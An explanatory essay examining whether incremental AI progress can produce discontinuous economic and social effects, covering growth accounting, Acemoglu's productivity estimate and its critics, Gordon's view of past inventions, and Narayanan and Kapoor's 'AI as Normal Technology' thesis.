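# Whether Incremental AI Progress Can Have Discontinuous Effects on Society

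## What counts as incremental progress and as discontinuous impact

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved over the past fifteen years mostly through small refinements of existing methods. Some people infer from this that AI will change society gradually, or not very much. Whether that follows depends on what "incremental progress" and "discontinuous impact" mean. Incremental progress is technical improvement in small steps using known methods. A discontinuous impact is a change in society much faster than the trend before it, so anyone who claims one has to say what they are measuring and over what period.

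The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* in August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released its model GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception. He argued that earlier models had improved by leaps because companies enlarged pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. When this began to bring smaller gains, companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport concluded that post-training could make products incrementally better but could not produce the leaps that technology executives' predictions required. For example, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had said that half of entry-level white-collar jobs might disappear within one to five years.

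Newport's suggestion that AI might stay at about that level for a while has not held up well. By 2026, the essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* could cite new mathematical proofs by AI systems, including an OpenAI model's refutation of a central conjecture in discrete geometry. But whether the reasoning is right doesn't depend on the forecast. If AI does advance by increments, does it follow that its effects will be gradual, or small?

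### Small steps can come quickly

"Incremental" describes how an improvement comes about, not how quickly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on the risks of AI with broadly human-level ability, attributes the long-run gains in AI to more computing power, more data, and algorithms that make better use of both. It cites estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Over roughly the same period, the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Together, these trends increased effective computing power around elevenfold a year. For comparison, mobile phone adoption at its fastest, in the 1980s, doubled each year.

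The same paper assumes that general AI capabilities will keep rising fairly smoothly with these inputs, but not necessarily over calendar time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, the research input itself could rise sharply, and capability with it. Capability would then rise smoothly relative to research effort but jump in calendar time, so a claim that AI capabilities are growing gradually needs to specify which measure it uses.

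### General-purpose technologies

Economists who study large technological changes often sort them with a concept from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1995. A general-purpose technology meets three criteria:

- It spreads to most sectors of the economy.
- It keeps improving.
- It prompts further inventions among the people who use it.

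The last criterion matters most. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call it "innovational complementarities", meaning that when the core technology improves, research and development in the industries that use it becomes more productive. Their example is the electric motor, which cut factories' energy costs and also let engineers design better factories.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare how the light bulb and the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current, affected productivity growth. Light bulbs made workplaces safer and easier to see in, and productivity grew faster while they spread. Once every workplace had them, growth returned to its old rate, but output remained permanently higher. The dynamo led to a succession of new products and factory designs, whose temporary boosts overlapped and kept growth elevated for much longer. They add another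 category, inventions that make research more efficient, such as the compound microscope. They conclude that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, has characteristics of both a general-purpose technology and a research tool, though they expect integrating it into the economy to take a long time.

Calling AI a general-purpose technology doesn't settle how much it will matter, because the label has been applied so widely. Lists of such technologies now run from the domestication of plants to lean production, and the economic historians David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worried that the concept was "getting out of hand", since history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. The label does weaken Newport's inference, though. Continual improvement is part of the definition, and electricity, the standard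 example, had large effects, so incremental progress can't by itself be a sign that a technology is minor.

### Productivity and growth accounting

Much of the argument about AI's effects is about productivity statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, defines the two main ones for the United States. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when technology improves, but also when workers become more skilled or get more equipment. Total factor productivity is output relative to labor and capital combined, so its growth is the part of output growth that does not come from using more labor or capital.

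The method for separating the parts comes from the economist Robert Solow, who published it in 1957. Write output as *Q = A × f(K, L)*, where *K* is capital, *L* is labor and *A* stands for the state of technology. Taking the rate of change of both sides gives the growth accounting identity:

*output growth = (capital's share × capital growth) + (labor's share × labor growth) + residual*

The shares are the fractions of total income that go to capital and to labor. They are the right weights if markets are competitive, so that each input earns what it adds to output. They sum to one if doubling both inputs would double output. The residual is the growth of *A*, total factor productivity.

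In 2025, for example, output in US private business outside farming grew 2.6%, capital 2.7% and labor 1.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). With a capital share of about 0.4, inferred from the published figures, capital contributed about 1.1 percentage points of the output growth and labor about 0.7, leaving a residual of just under 0.9. The Bureau published 0.8%, which it calculated from unrounded data.

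Three features of these measures matter for AI. First, the residual includes the effects of better management and economies of scale as well as new technology. Second, some effects of new technology fall outside the residual. When a company buys servers to run AI models, it adds capital, and the identity attributes part of any resulting output to that capital. In 2025, growth in capital per hour worked contributed 0.9 percentage points to labor productivity growth, slightly more than total factor productivity did. Third, the Bureau counts only the output of private business, which excludes general government, households and nonprofit institutions, so a large change in how a state school teaches would barely register.

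The Bureau divides the years from 1990 to 2025 into four periods, and in each of them total factor productivity in this sector grew by an average of between 0.6% and 1.3% a year. A sustained rise to 3% would be a clear discontinuity in the growth rate.

### Four things that can be discontinuous

People who disagree about whether AI will be "disruptive" are often talking about different quantities. At least four of these quantities can change abruptly, and one can do so without the others.

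Discontinuities have been studied most in technical measures, such as the speed of an aircraft or the score of an AI model on a test. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports on a search through 37 technological trends, which found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its previous trend. One was the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. The size of this jump is open to dispute because it depends on the earlier trend. If ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was around 400 years early, but warships of the period seem to have been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, which would make it only 11 to 13 years early. The ship had very little effect on society. It apparently never filled its holds and lost money for years before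 it was sold and used to lay telegraph cable. The project behind the search, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), accordingly looks separately for jumps in AI performance and jumps in socially important measures.

AI test scores have a similar problem. On a test that gives credit only when all ten steps of an answer are right, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its score from about 35% to about 90%, if errors are independent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reviews work finding that most apparent jumps in one large collection of tests involved this kind of scoring. The paper rightly adds that such scores are often the ones people care about. An engineer, for example, can't use a ten-step calculation with one wrong step.

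The rate of adoption can also jump, but the size of the jump depends on whether one counts users or how much they use the technology. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example. In August 2024, when the product category was less than two years old, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish adoption, a decision by one person or firm, from diffusion, the wider spread of a technology into regular use, along with the changes in work and organization that make it useful. Diffusion can lag far behind adoption.

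The growth rate of the economy, or of a large part of it, can also change discontinuously. David and Wright describe how total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. They call this a "remarkable discontinuity". Its main technological source was electric power, which had been in commercial use for decades.

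Finally, a change can be discontinuous in who or what does a kind of work. Chess is a small, clear example. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer playing as a team would beat the strongest computer alone. *AI is Not Normal Technology* recounts that the human partner had become useless by around 2013. This change did not show up in national output. A similar change in medicine or government might matter a great deal to people even in years when economic growth looked ordinary.

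### The inference in steps

With these distinctions in hand, the reasoning that leads from incremental progress to modest effects looks like this:

1. AI advances by small improvements to known methods.
2. Technologies that advance this way have gradual effects.
3. Gradual effects are modest.
4. So AI's effects will be modest.

The opening premise's description of AI is roughly right, and people on several sides of the debate accept it. The problems are in the next two premises, either of which can be false while the other is true. One is an inference from the method of progress to the pace of social change, and the other is an inference from that pace to the final size of the change.

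Slight improvements can add up until something becomes worth doing at all, so an incremental method does not guarantee a gradual pace. Inferring one from the other has some intuitive appeal, because a product that is only slightly better than the last version gives its users only slightly more reason to change what they do. But in one case from Grace's study, aircraft gained speed and range bit by bit from 1903 without shortening travel time across the Atlantic for sixteen years, because none could cross nonstop. In 1919 one could, and it made the trip about four times as fast as the record-holding ocean liner.

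Narayanan and Kapoor, who are among the best-known advocates of the view that AI will change society slowly, reject the link between the pace of AI progress and the pace of its effects. They think AI methods could improve suddenly, but that the improvements would still affect the economy slowly because companies have to build applications and people have to change how they work. They say this argument would apply even if progress in methods could be sped up without limit.

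Gradual change can add up to a large change. Over 40 years, growth of 1% a year multiplies output by about 1.5, while growth of 3% a year multiplies it by about 3.3. The faster-growing economy ends up more than twice as large as the slower one if they start at the same size, though no single year's growth looks dramatic. In the US, private business output outside farming grew by an average of 2.9% a year from 1987 to 2025, which nearly tripled it.

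A sudden change can also be small. If an economy that normally grows 2% a year gets a one-off gain of 5%, growth jumps to about 7% for one year and then falls back, leaving the economy 5% larger than it would have been. If the economy instead grows 3% a year for 40 years, it ends up about 48% larger than it would have been at 2%, although newspapers would notice the one-year jump and probably miss this gradual change.

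An impact can be large by measures other than economic output. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that incremental AI development could end in catastrophe through a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and other systems, without any single transformative advance. That forecast may be wrong, but the slowness of the loss would not make it less serious. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related point against Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that gradual impacts do not imply that AI is a normal technology. This criticism is only partly fair to them, since they count electricity as "normal" and say outright that they are not playing down AI's impact, but it applies fully to anyone who assumes that gradual impacts must be modest.

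The pace of change still matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which considers what would happen if AI progress began to accelerate itself, points out that the costs of restructuring an economy may rise with the speed of the change. Some economists make that argument about the "China Shock", the surge of Chinese imports that hurt American manufacturing towns. When a trade disappears over 30 years, its workers can retire from it, but when it disappears in three, many have to find other work.

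### Three positions

Writers on AI's effects fall into roughly three camps, according to which of these links they accept. Some expect a modest effect. In *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) predicts a minimal impact on measured gross domestic product in the short and medium run and compares AI to the spreadsheet program Excel. Others, including Narayanan and Kapoor, expect a large but slow effect. The economist Robin Hanson agrees in the Overcoming Bias post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, forecasting that AI, as a general-purpose technology (GPT), will take decades to have a big economic impact. A third camp holds that steady progress can have sudden effects, because a technology that improves bit by bit can become worth using all at once or, as the Google DeepMind paper allows, because AI could begin to speed up the research that improves it.

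## The case that AI's economic effect will be modest

The most careful argument for a modest effect starts from costs and does not depend on whether AI's methods are old or new. A technology saves money only on the work it does, so if AI does a small part of the economy's work somewhat more cheaply, the economy becomes slightly richer. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, used this reasoning in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) to estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by a cumulative increase of less than 1% over ten years.

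### Hulten's theorem

The estimate rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a technology improves a little, the effect on the whole economy is approximately

*gain in aggregate productivity ≈ share of spending that goes through the technology × improvement in the technology*

*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example in which one technology accounts for 20% of all spending. If its productivity falls by 10%, total output falls by 2%.

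Calculating the gain from a small change doesn't require details such as which firms buy from which or how they would rearrange production. If firms already produce at the lowest cost they can, small rearrangements gain them almost nothing, so the direct saving is nearly the whole gain. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that this result holds for any technology with constant returns to scale, provided the economy is efficient, but only as a first-order approximation.

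Hulten's theorem explains how an astonishing tool can have only a minor economic effect. The tool's benefit to its users adds to overall productivity only in proportion to their share of the economy's costs.

### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu applies the theorem to tasks, such as answering a customer's question or drafting a contract. His calculation needs four inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists them alongside the inputs used in later papers. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) trace the sources of most of Acemoglu's inputs.

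- **Exposed share, 20%.** This is the share of GDP from tasks that AI could speed up significantly. It comes from ratings of tasks by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues.
- **Profitable share, 23%.** AI may be able to do a task without being worth the cost of installing it. A study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues found that US firms would profit from adopting it in 23% of the tasks it could do.
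- **Labor cost saving, 27%.** This averages two experiments, one in which professional writing and analysis improved by 40% and one in which customer service improved by 14%.
- **Labor share, 53.5%.** AI here saves labor, and labor makes up only about half the cost of the exposed tasks.

Multiplying them gives

*0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066*

or 0.66% over ten years, about 0.07 percentage points a year. Total factor productivity in US private business has grown by roughly 1% a year since 1990, so an addition of this size would be very hard to detect.

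The estimated gain is small mainly because of the first two inputs, which together imply that firms will use AI profitably in only 4.6% of the economy's tasks. Even if AI did all the labor in those tasks at no cost, the formula would give a gain of only about 2.5%.

The first draft used a slightly higher labor share, 57%, which raised the result to 0.71%. It also contained a lower estimate, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes. The experiments behind the 27% figure tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Acemoglu expects AI to help less with the many tasks that depend on context and have no such measure, such as diagnosing an unusual illness. Allowing for this lowered the draft's estimate to 0.55%, and a revision the following month put it at 0.53%.

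GDP should rise by more than productivity does, because better technology attracts investment. Acemoglu's figure for the decade is between 1% and 1.5%.

### Changing the inputs

Aghion and Bunel used the same formula in June 2024 and got a result ten times as large:

*0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068*

That is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. They disagree with Acemoglu about three inputs, including exposure and cost savings. For exposure, they use a study's estimate that AI could do 60% of US work, which is based on which human abilities AI can match rather than on ratings of individual tasks. For cost savings, they include an experiment in which programmers improved by 56%, which Acemoglu had excluded because the task was too narrow.

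Aghion and Bunel's best point is that a ten-year forecast should not hold the profitable share of exposed tasks fixed at 23%. That figure assumes that using AI will cost as much in ten years as it did when Svanberg and colleagues did their study. Aghion and Bunel cite an estimate that computing costs have been falling by 22% a year. At that rate, the study implies that about half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating within a decade. If costs halved every year, about 80% would be.

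Their exposure figure is weaker because it measures a share of tasks, not of GDP, and they have to assume that the two are similar. They also acknowledge that the evidence leaves much uncertain. Varying every input within its plausible range gives estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with Acemoglu's at the bottom of that range.

More recent estimates widen the range further. Korinek and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute, construct modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2030 but don't assign them probabilities. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, from December 2025, derives a much larger gain per task from experiments with consultants, analysts and managers. The table starts from Acemoglu's inputs and changes one at a time.

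| Input changed | Acemoglu's value | New value | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.7% |
| Exposed share | 20% | 50% (Korinek and colleagues, extreme) | 1.7% |
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% (Aghion and Bunel) | 2.0% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% (Aghion and Bunel) | 1.4% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 60% (Korinek and colleagues, extreme) | 1.7% |
| Labor cost saving | 27% | 40% (Aghion and Bunel) | 1.0% |
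| Labor cost saving | 27% | 55% (Korinek and colleagues, extreme) | 1.4% |
| Labor cost saving | 27% | 64% (*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*) | 1.6% |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 60% (Korinek and colleagues) | 0.7% |

The definitions don't match perfectly. Korinek and colleagues, for example, use the share of tasks on which people actually use AI, rather than the share on which using it would be profitable. Still, it is clear enough that exposure matters most, followed by the profitable share, and that the labor share hardly matters. A 10% increase in any input raises the result by 10%, so exposure matters most only because researchers disagree more about it than about the other inputs.

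No single change in the table raises the gain above 2%. A forecast is large only when several inputs are high together, because the differences multiply. Using the table's highest value for every input gives a gain of almost 14%, about twenty times Acemoglu's figure.

The exposure figures of 20% and 50% lie near the low and high ends of the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, so the disagreement is largely about how to read a single study. Korinek and colleagues also report a measure based on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. By late 2025, people were already making significant use of it in tasks that made up about 14% of work, on a conservative count, which makes 20% look low for the mid-2030s. But use within those tasks is still limited, at about 10% in mid-2026 by Korinek and colleagues' estimate.

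The largest estimates of savings per task deserve more suspicion. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by 8%. It projects this forward to an average productivity boost of 175%, then multiplies that by an exposed share of 19.9% and a labor share of 57% to get a gain of about 20% over ten years. But a worker who is 175% more productive does 2.75 times as much in an hour, so a given job takes 36% of the time it used to, a saving of 64%. Using 64% instead of 175% lowers the gain to about 7%. The calculation also leaves out the profitable share, so it assumes that firms will use AI for every task it could help with. Including Acemoglu's figure of 23% for that share lowers the gain to below 2%.

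Anthropic's own numbers show how much estimates of AI's economic effect depend on the source of the data on savings. *AI Economics* (2026) contrasts Acemoglu's estimate with one of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year from Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses data on how people use Claude. Korinek and colleagues instead based their starting value for the gain per task on field trials and leading firms, and it is about a quarter of an earlier estimate based on conversations with Claude.

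Their modest scenario shows that Acemoglu's estimate remains possible. In it, AI affects 20% of tasks by 2030, people use it in 20% of those cases, and each use cuts costs by about 26%. Productivity rises 0.7% in six years, almost exactly the gain Acemoglu estimates over ten.

### What Acemoglu has said since

Acemoglu has kept his estimate but is now more willing to grant that AI is improving. *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 he rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would arrive within a few years. In June, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he still forecast a gain of about 0.55% over the decade, with AI profitably automating about 5% of tasks.

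In July, Acemoglu told *The Washington Post* that there had been "an acceleration" around the turn of the year, and that AI agents were much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks (remarks reproduced by MIT News). By October, he was calling AI "potentially very important and transformative" in an online debate collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). He also told Partridge, in *No need to run from the robots*, that all such predictions, including his own, are "hugely uncertain".

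These statements are consistent if the recent improvements affect only a small part of the economy's work. Still, better agents should raise at least two of his inputs, the share of tasks AI can help with and the saving on each. He has not published a new calculation, and productivity data don't yet require one. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small so far.

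In the June interview, Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that really large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. His forecast therefore depends on how soon such AI arrives. He doubts it is near because current models can't read a room, make non-obvious connections between fields or handle complex professional work reliably.

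The doubt about connections has become harder to sustain. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) cite it as evidence that AI's capabilities are already exploding. But a mathematical proof is little evidence of reliability in ordinary jobs. Moll and Imas think economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, though their baseline of 4% to 5% is far above Acemoglu's.

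Acemoglu thinks AI's social effects could still be large. He and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for automation that replaces many workers but saves little money. If a company replaces a call center with software that is only 5% cheaper, productivity barely rises, but everyone in the call center loses their job.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up savings on things the economy already does, so it leaves out new products and new kinds of work. It also omits improvements in tasks that machines already perform, such as better search results from the same computers. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this second omission the paper's "chief sin", arguing that such improvements can have huge effects on growth and that Acemoglu dismisses them without good evidence.

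This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats 0.66% as an estimate of everything AI will do. It applies less to Acemoglu's wider view, because he agrees that new tasks matter. He told Lichtenberg that they are the real way for AI to make workers more valuable, and gave podcasts as an example, which greatly expanded the demand for news. He complains that the industry is mostly building AI that doesn't create such tasks. He also warns that some new tasks, such as designing better ways to manipulate people online, could add to GDP while making life worse.

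Aghion and Bunel's estimate also leaves out AI's effect on research. If AI helps scientists find new ideas, productivity could keep rising after firms have finished automating existing tasks. They say their estimate may be a lower bound for this reason, although they think a lack of competition among AI companies could reduce the gains. Korinek and colleagues do include research and find that it adds well under 1% to labor productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. In their model, a larger economy spends more on research, but ideas accumulate slowly and physical work still slows research. They leave out some ways automated research could speed up further automation, so their figure is probably also a lower bound.

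Hulten's theorem is also an approximation: it uses today's spending shares, but large improvements change those shares. If people can't easily substitute one task for another, a task that becomes much cheaper takes up a smaller share of total spending, so further improvements in it matter less. If they can substitute easily, they do more of the cheaper task, and the gain is larger than the theorem predicts.

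For the range of outcomes economists usually discuss, multiplying the four inputs introduces only a small error. In the extreme scenario, it gives a productivity gain of 14.4%, while the full model gives 13.4%. That gap is far smaller than the differences in the inputs. However, the comparison assumes that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, and it runs only to 2030.

The gap between productivity and output is more important. In the same scenario, GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI, more than double the gain in total factor productivity. Much of the difference comes from heavy investment in software and computers, which growth accounting credits to capital rather than to productivity.

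### Gordon and the great inventions

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, reaches a similar conclusion from history. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed life more than anything since, and that nothing in sight will match them. In that century American homes gained electric light, running water, indoor toilets and central heating. Cars and aircraft replaced horses, and far fewer children died of infectious diseases.

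Many of these changes could happen only once. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958, and passengers today go no faster. A country that has moved from farms to cities can't do so again. Gordon argues that progress since 1970 has been concentrated in entertainment, communication and computing, which make up a narrower part of life. Since then, total factor productivity has grown at about a third of its rate between 1920 and 1970, and the computer boom of the 1990s raised that rate only temporarily.

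In an earlier paper he offered readers a choice. They could keep only what had been invented by 2002, including running water and indoor toilets, or they could also have everything invented since but give up running water and indoor toilets. He found that most people chose the first option.

The example illustrates the same point as Hulten's theorem, that an invention matters in proportion to how much of life it touches. But that reasoning doesn't clearly favor Gordon when applied to AI. Korinek and colleagues classify 62% of American workers as being in cognitive occupations, a group that runs from managers to office clerks. A technology that could do most of their work would touch far more of the economy than the smartphone did. Most inventions since 1970 have been narrower than electricity, but that history can't establish how much of this work AI will be able to do, so forecasts still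 depend on estimates of the exposed share.

### From old techniques to small effects

Neither Acemoglu nor Gordon argues that AI will have little effect because its techniques are old. None of Acemoglu's four inputs measures novelty, and Gordon ranks inventions by what they did for people. Newport comes closer to that argument, but his reason was that the technique was running out of large gains.

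A blunter version holds that language models are just statistics on a large scale, and so can't change very much. People who say this often borrow the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. But their paper warned about the harm large language models could do, including environmental damage and the spread of bias, and did not argue that the models would have little effect.

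Some economists treat AI as a continuation of older technology without concluding that its effects will be minor. Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest that self-driving cars and AI-written radiology reports may follow naturally from autopilots and MRI machines. They start from this assumption so they can learn from earlier automation, and later drop it to explore other possibilities.

The blunt version fails because knowing how a model works doesn't supply any of the numbers in the calculation. A law firm that knows a model predicts words still doesn't know how many of its contracts the model can review, or how much money that would save. A better argument is that statistical methods have a persistent weakness, such as making confident mistakes, that more data and computing power won't cure. If so, firms would have to keep paying people to check the output, and both the profitable share and the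 savings would stay low. That could be true, but it is a claim about error rates and the cost of checking, and the same weakness would be just as serious in a new technique.

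## The case that AI's effects will be large but slow

Acemoglu and Gordon expect a modest effect because they doubt that AI will improve enough of what people do. Other writers expect AI to change most of what people do, but over decades. The best-known statement of this view is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They divide the path from a research result to a change in society into four stages and argue that something limits the speed of each.

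### The four stages

The table follows the slides of Narayanan's World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Unreliability; the need to learn from real use |
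| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

**Methods.** Narayanan and Kapoor think AI researchers slow their own progress by crowding into the same ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has dominated for most of the past ten years despite well-known limitations. This limit on progress looks weak after AI's mathematical results of 2026, but that matters little to their main argument, which concerns the later stages.

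**Products.** A method has to work reliably before it can become a product people depend on. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better data, which further improved performance. AlphaZero needed only a few hours because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because a mistake can kill someone, so developers could expand testing only gradually.

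Some faults appear only in real use. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, gives the example of Waymo's driverless cars, which crowded into a parking lot and honked at one another in the middle of the night. It also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor assume AI will need feedback from real use in many fields. That is plausible for nursing or running a warehouse, where much of the knowledge is unwritten and differs between workplaces, but less so for mathematics and some programming, where a computer can check the work.

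**Early adoption.** A company can release software to millions of people in a day, but users need time to change their habits and learn where it fails. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from tools that predict what a person will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. They listed about 50 uses of such tools and found that most rely on decades-old statistical methods, usually regression on a few hand-picked variables.

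They blame this lag largely on safety, because complicated models can fail in ways that testers miss. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found.

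Caution may not fully explain the lag, though. If a complicated model predicts crime hardly better than regression does, a court loses little by keeping the old method. In that case, the lag is weak evidence of how courts would treat a much better tool.

**Adaptation.** The largest gains often require organizations to restructure, as factories did to make good use of electric motors. Laws and professional norms may have to change too, and nobody can make those changes alone. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernizing it.

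In his slides, Narayanan also gives the example of radiology. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiology is now projected to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, since he doesn't think the projected growth is explained by any known skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

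### What faster AI progress would change

Suppose, for illustration, that a new use of AI takes two years of research, three years to become a good product, five to gain regular users and fifteen for organizations and laws to adapt. The whole process takes 25 years, and it would still take 23 if AI research became instantaneous.

In practice the stages overlap, and developers need early users' experience to improve the product. But the example shows why Narayanan and Kapoor can be relaxed about the speed of research. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5, the same event that prompted Newport's article. In their view, neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their thesis. They apply this even to AI that improves its own design, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system.

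The argument depends mainly on whether AI can also shorten the later stages. Much of the work in them is thinking and writing, such as redesigning a workflow, training staff or preparing evidence for a regulator. If AI halved the time for all three later stages in the example, the remaining 23 years would fall to 11.5. But faster thinking wouldn't shorten other delays. A trial of a drug's five-year effects takes five years, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people.

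As that "shouldn't" suggests, some of the limits are choices. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a prescription as much as a prediction, and they want governments to regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear. Regulators introduced new curbs on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge to which automated trading is thought to have contributed. A government that abandoned such rules would remove part of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

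They think careless companies can also lose business, so not everything depends on regulators. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its license and fell behind. The argument is reasonable where accidents are visible and customers or regulators can punish the company responsible. It doesn't cover people who want to cause harm, whom the essay discusses separately, or military AI, which the essay leaves out.

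### How large is "large"?

The word "normal" in the title "AI as Normal Technology" has misled some readers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and that they expect profound effects, including some that nobody can predict. They note that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialized by September 2025. They tell people who expect rapid change that the world in 2027 will look much like it did in 2025. But they also think their expectations for AI's effect on work are more aggressive than those of most economists.

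They expect more and more of people's work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They compare this to the change brought by the Industrial Revolution. Most jobs before it were manual labor, but factory workers today spend much of their time monitoring and controlling machines, so what counts as work has changed almost completely before.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less clear about how much economic growth they expect. They usually compare AI to electricity, which suggests a lot of growth. But Narayanan also compares generative AI to the internet, which over a few decades became the medium for most knowledge work and devastated some professions, yet had only small effects on productivity. If AI follows the same pattern, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that it will profoundly change how people work, while Acemoglu is right about productivity.

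Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter Roots of Progress, is more definite about the size of AI's effects. In *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), he suggests that AI could begin a new era comparable to the agricultural and industrial ages, and that sustained growth of 10% a year or more is conceivable. But he guesses that the transition will take decades.

His main example is the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Factories took more than fifty years to adopt engines widely, and steamships and locomotives took about a century to appear. Two hundred years after Newcomen, farmers were still plowing with horses. Railroads at first increased the demand for horses, because goods still had to get from the station to farms and houses.

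But Crawford attributes the delay mostly to faults in the engine. Newcomen's design moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a mill. It burned so much fuel that it was profitable only where energy was cheap, and it was far too heavy to put on wheels. Farms had to wait for the internal combustion engine. So for much of this period, the effects of steam were slow because technical progress was slow. This differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, and it is less reassuring if AI itself is improving quickly. Crawford's other main example, the factories that had to be redesigned around electric motors, fits their argument better. He also observes that each great transition has been faster than the one before.

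### Large models as a social technology

Another group of writers compares AI to institutions rather than machines. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models are a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated, and should not be seen primarily as intelligent agents. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi develop the idea in *AI as Social Technology* (2026).

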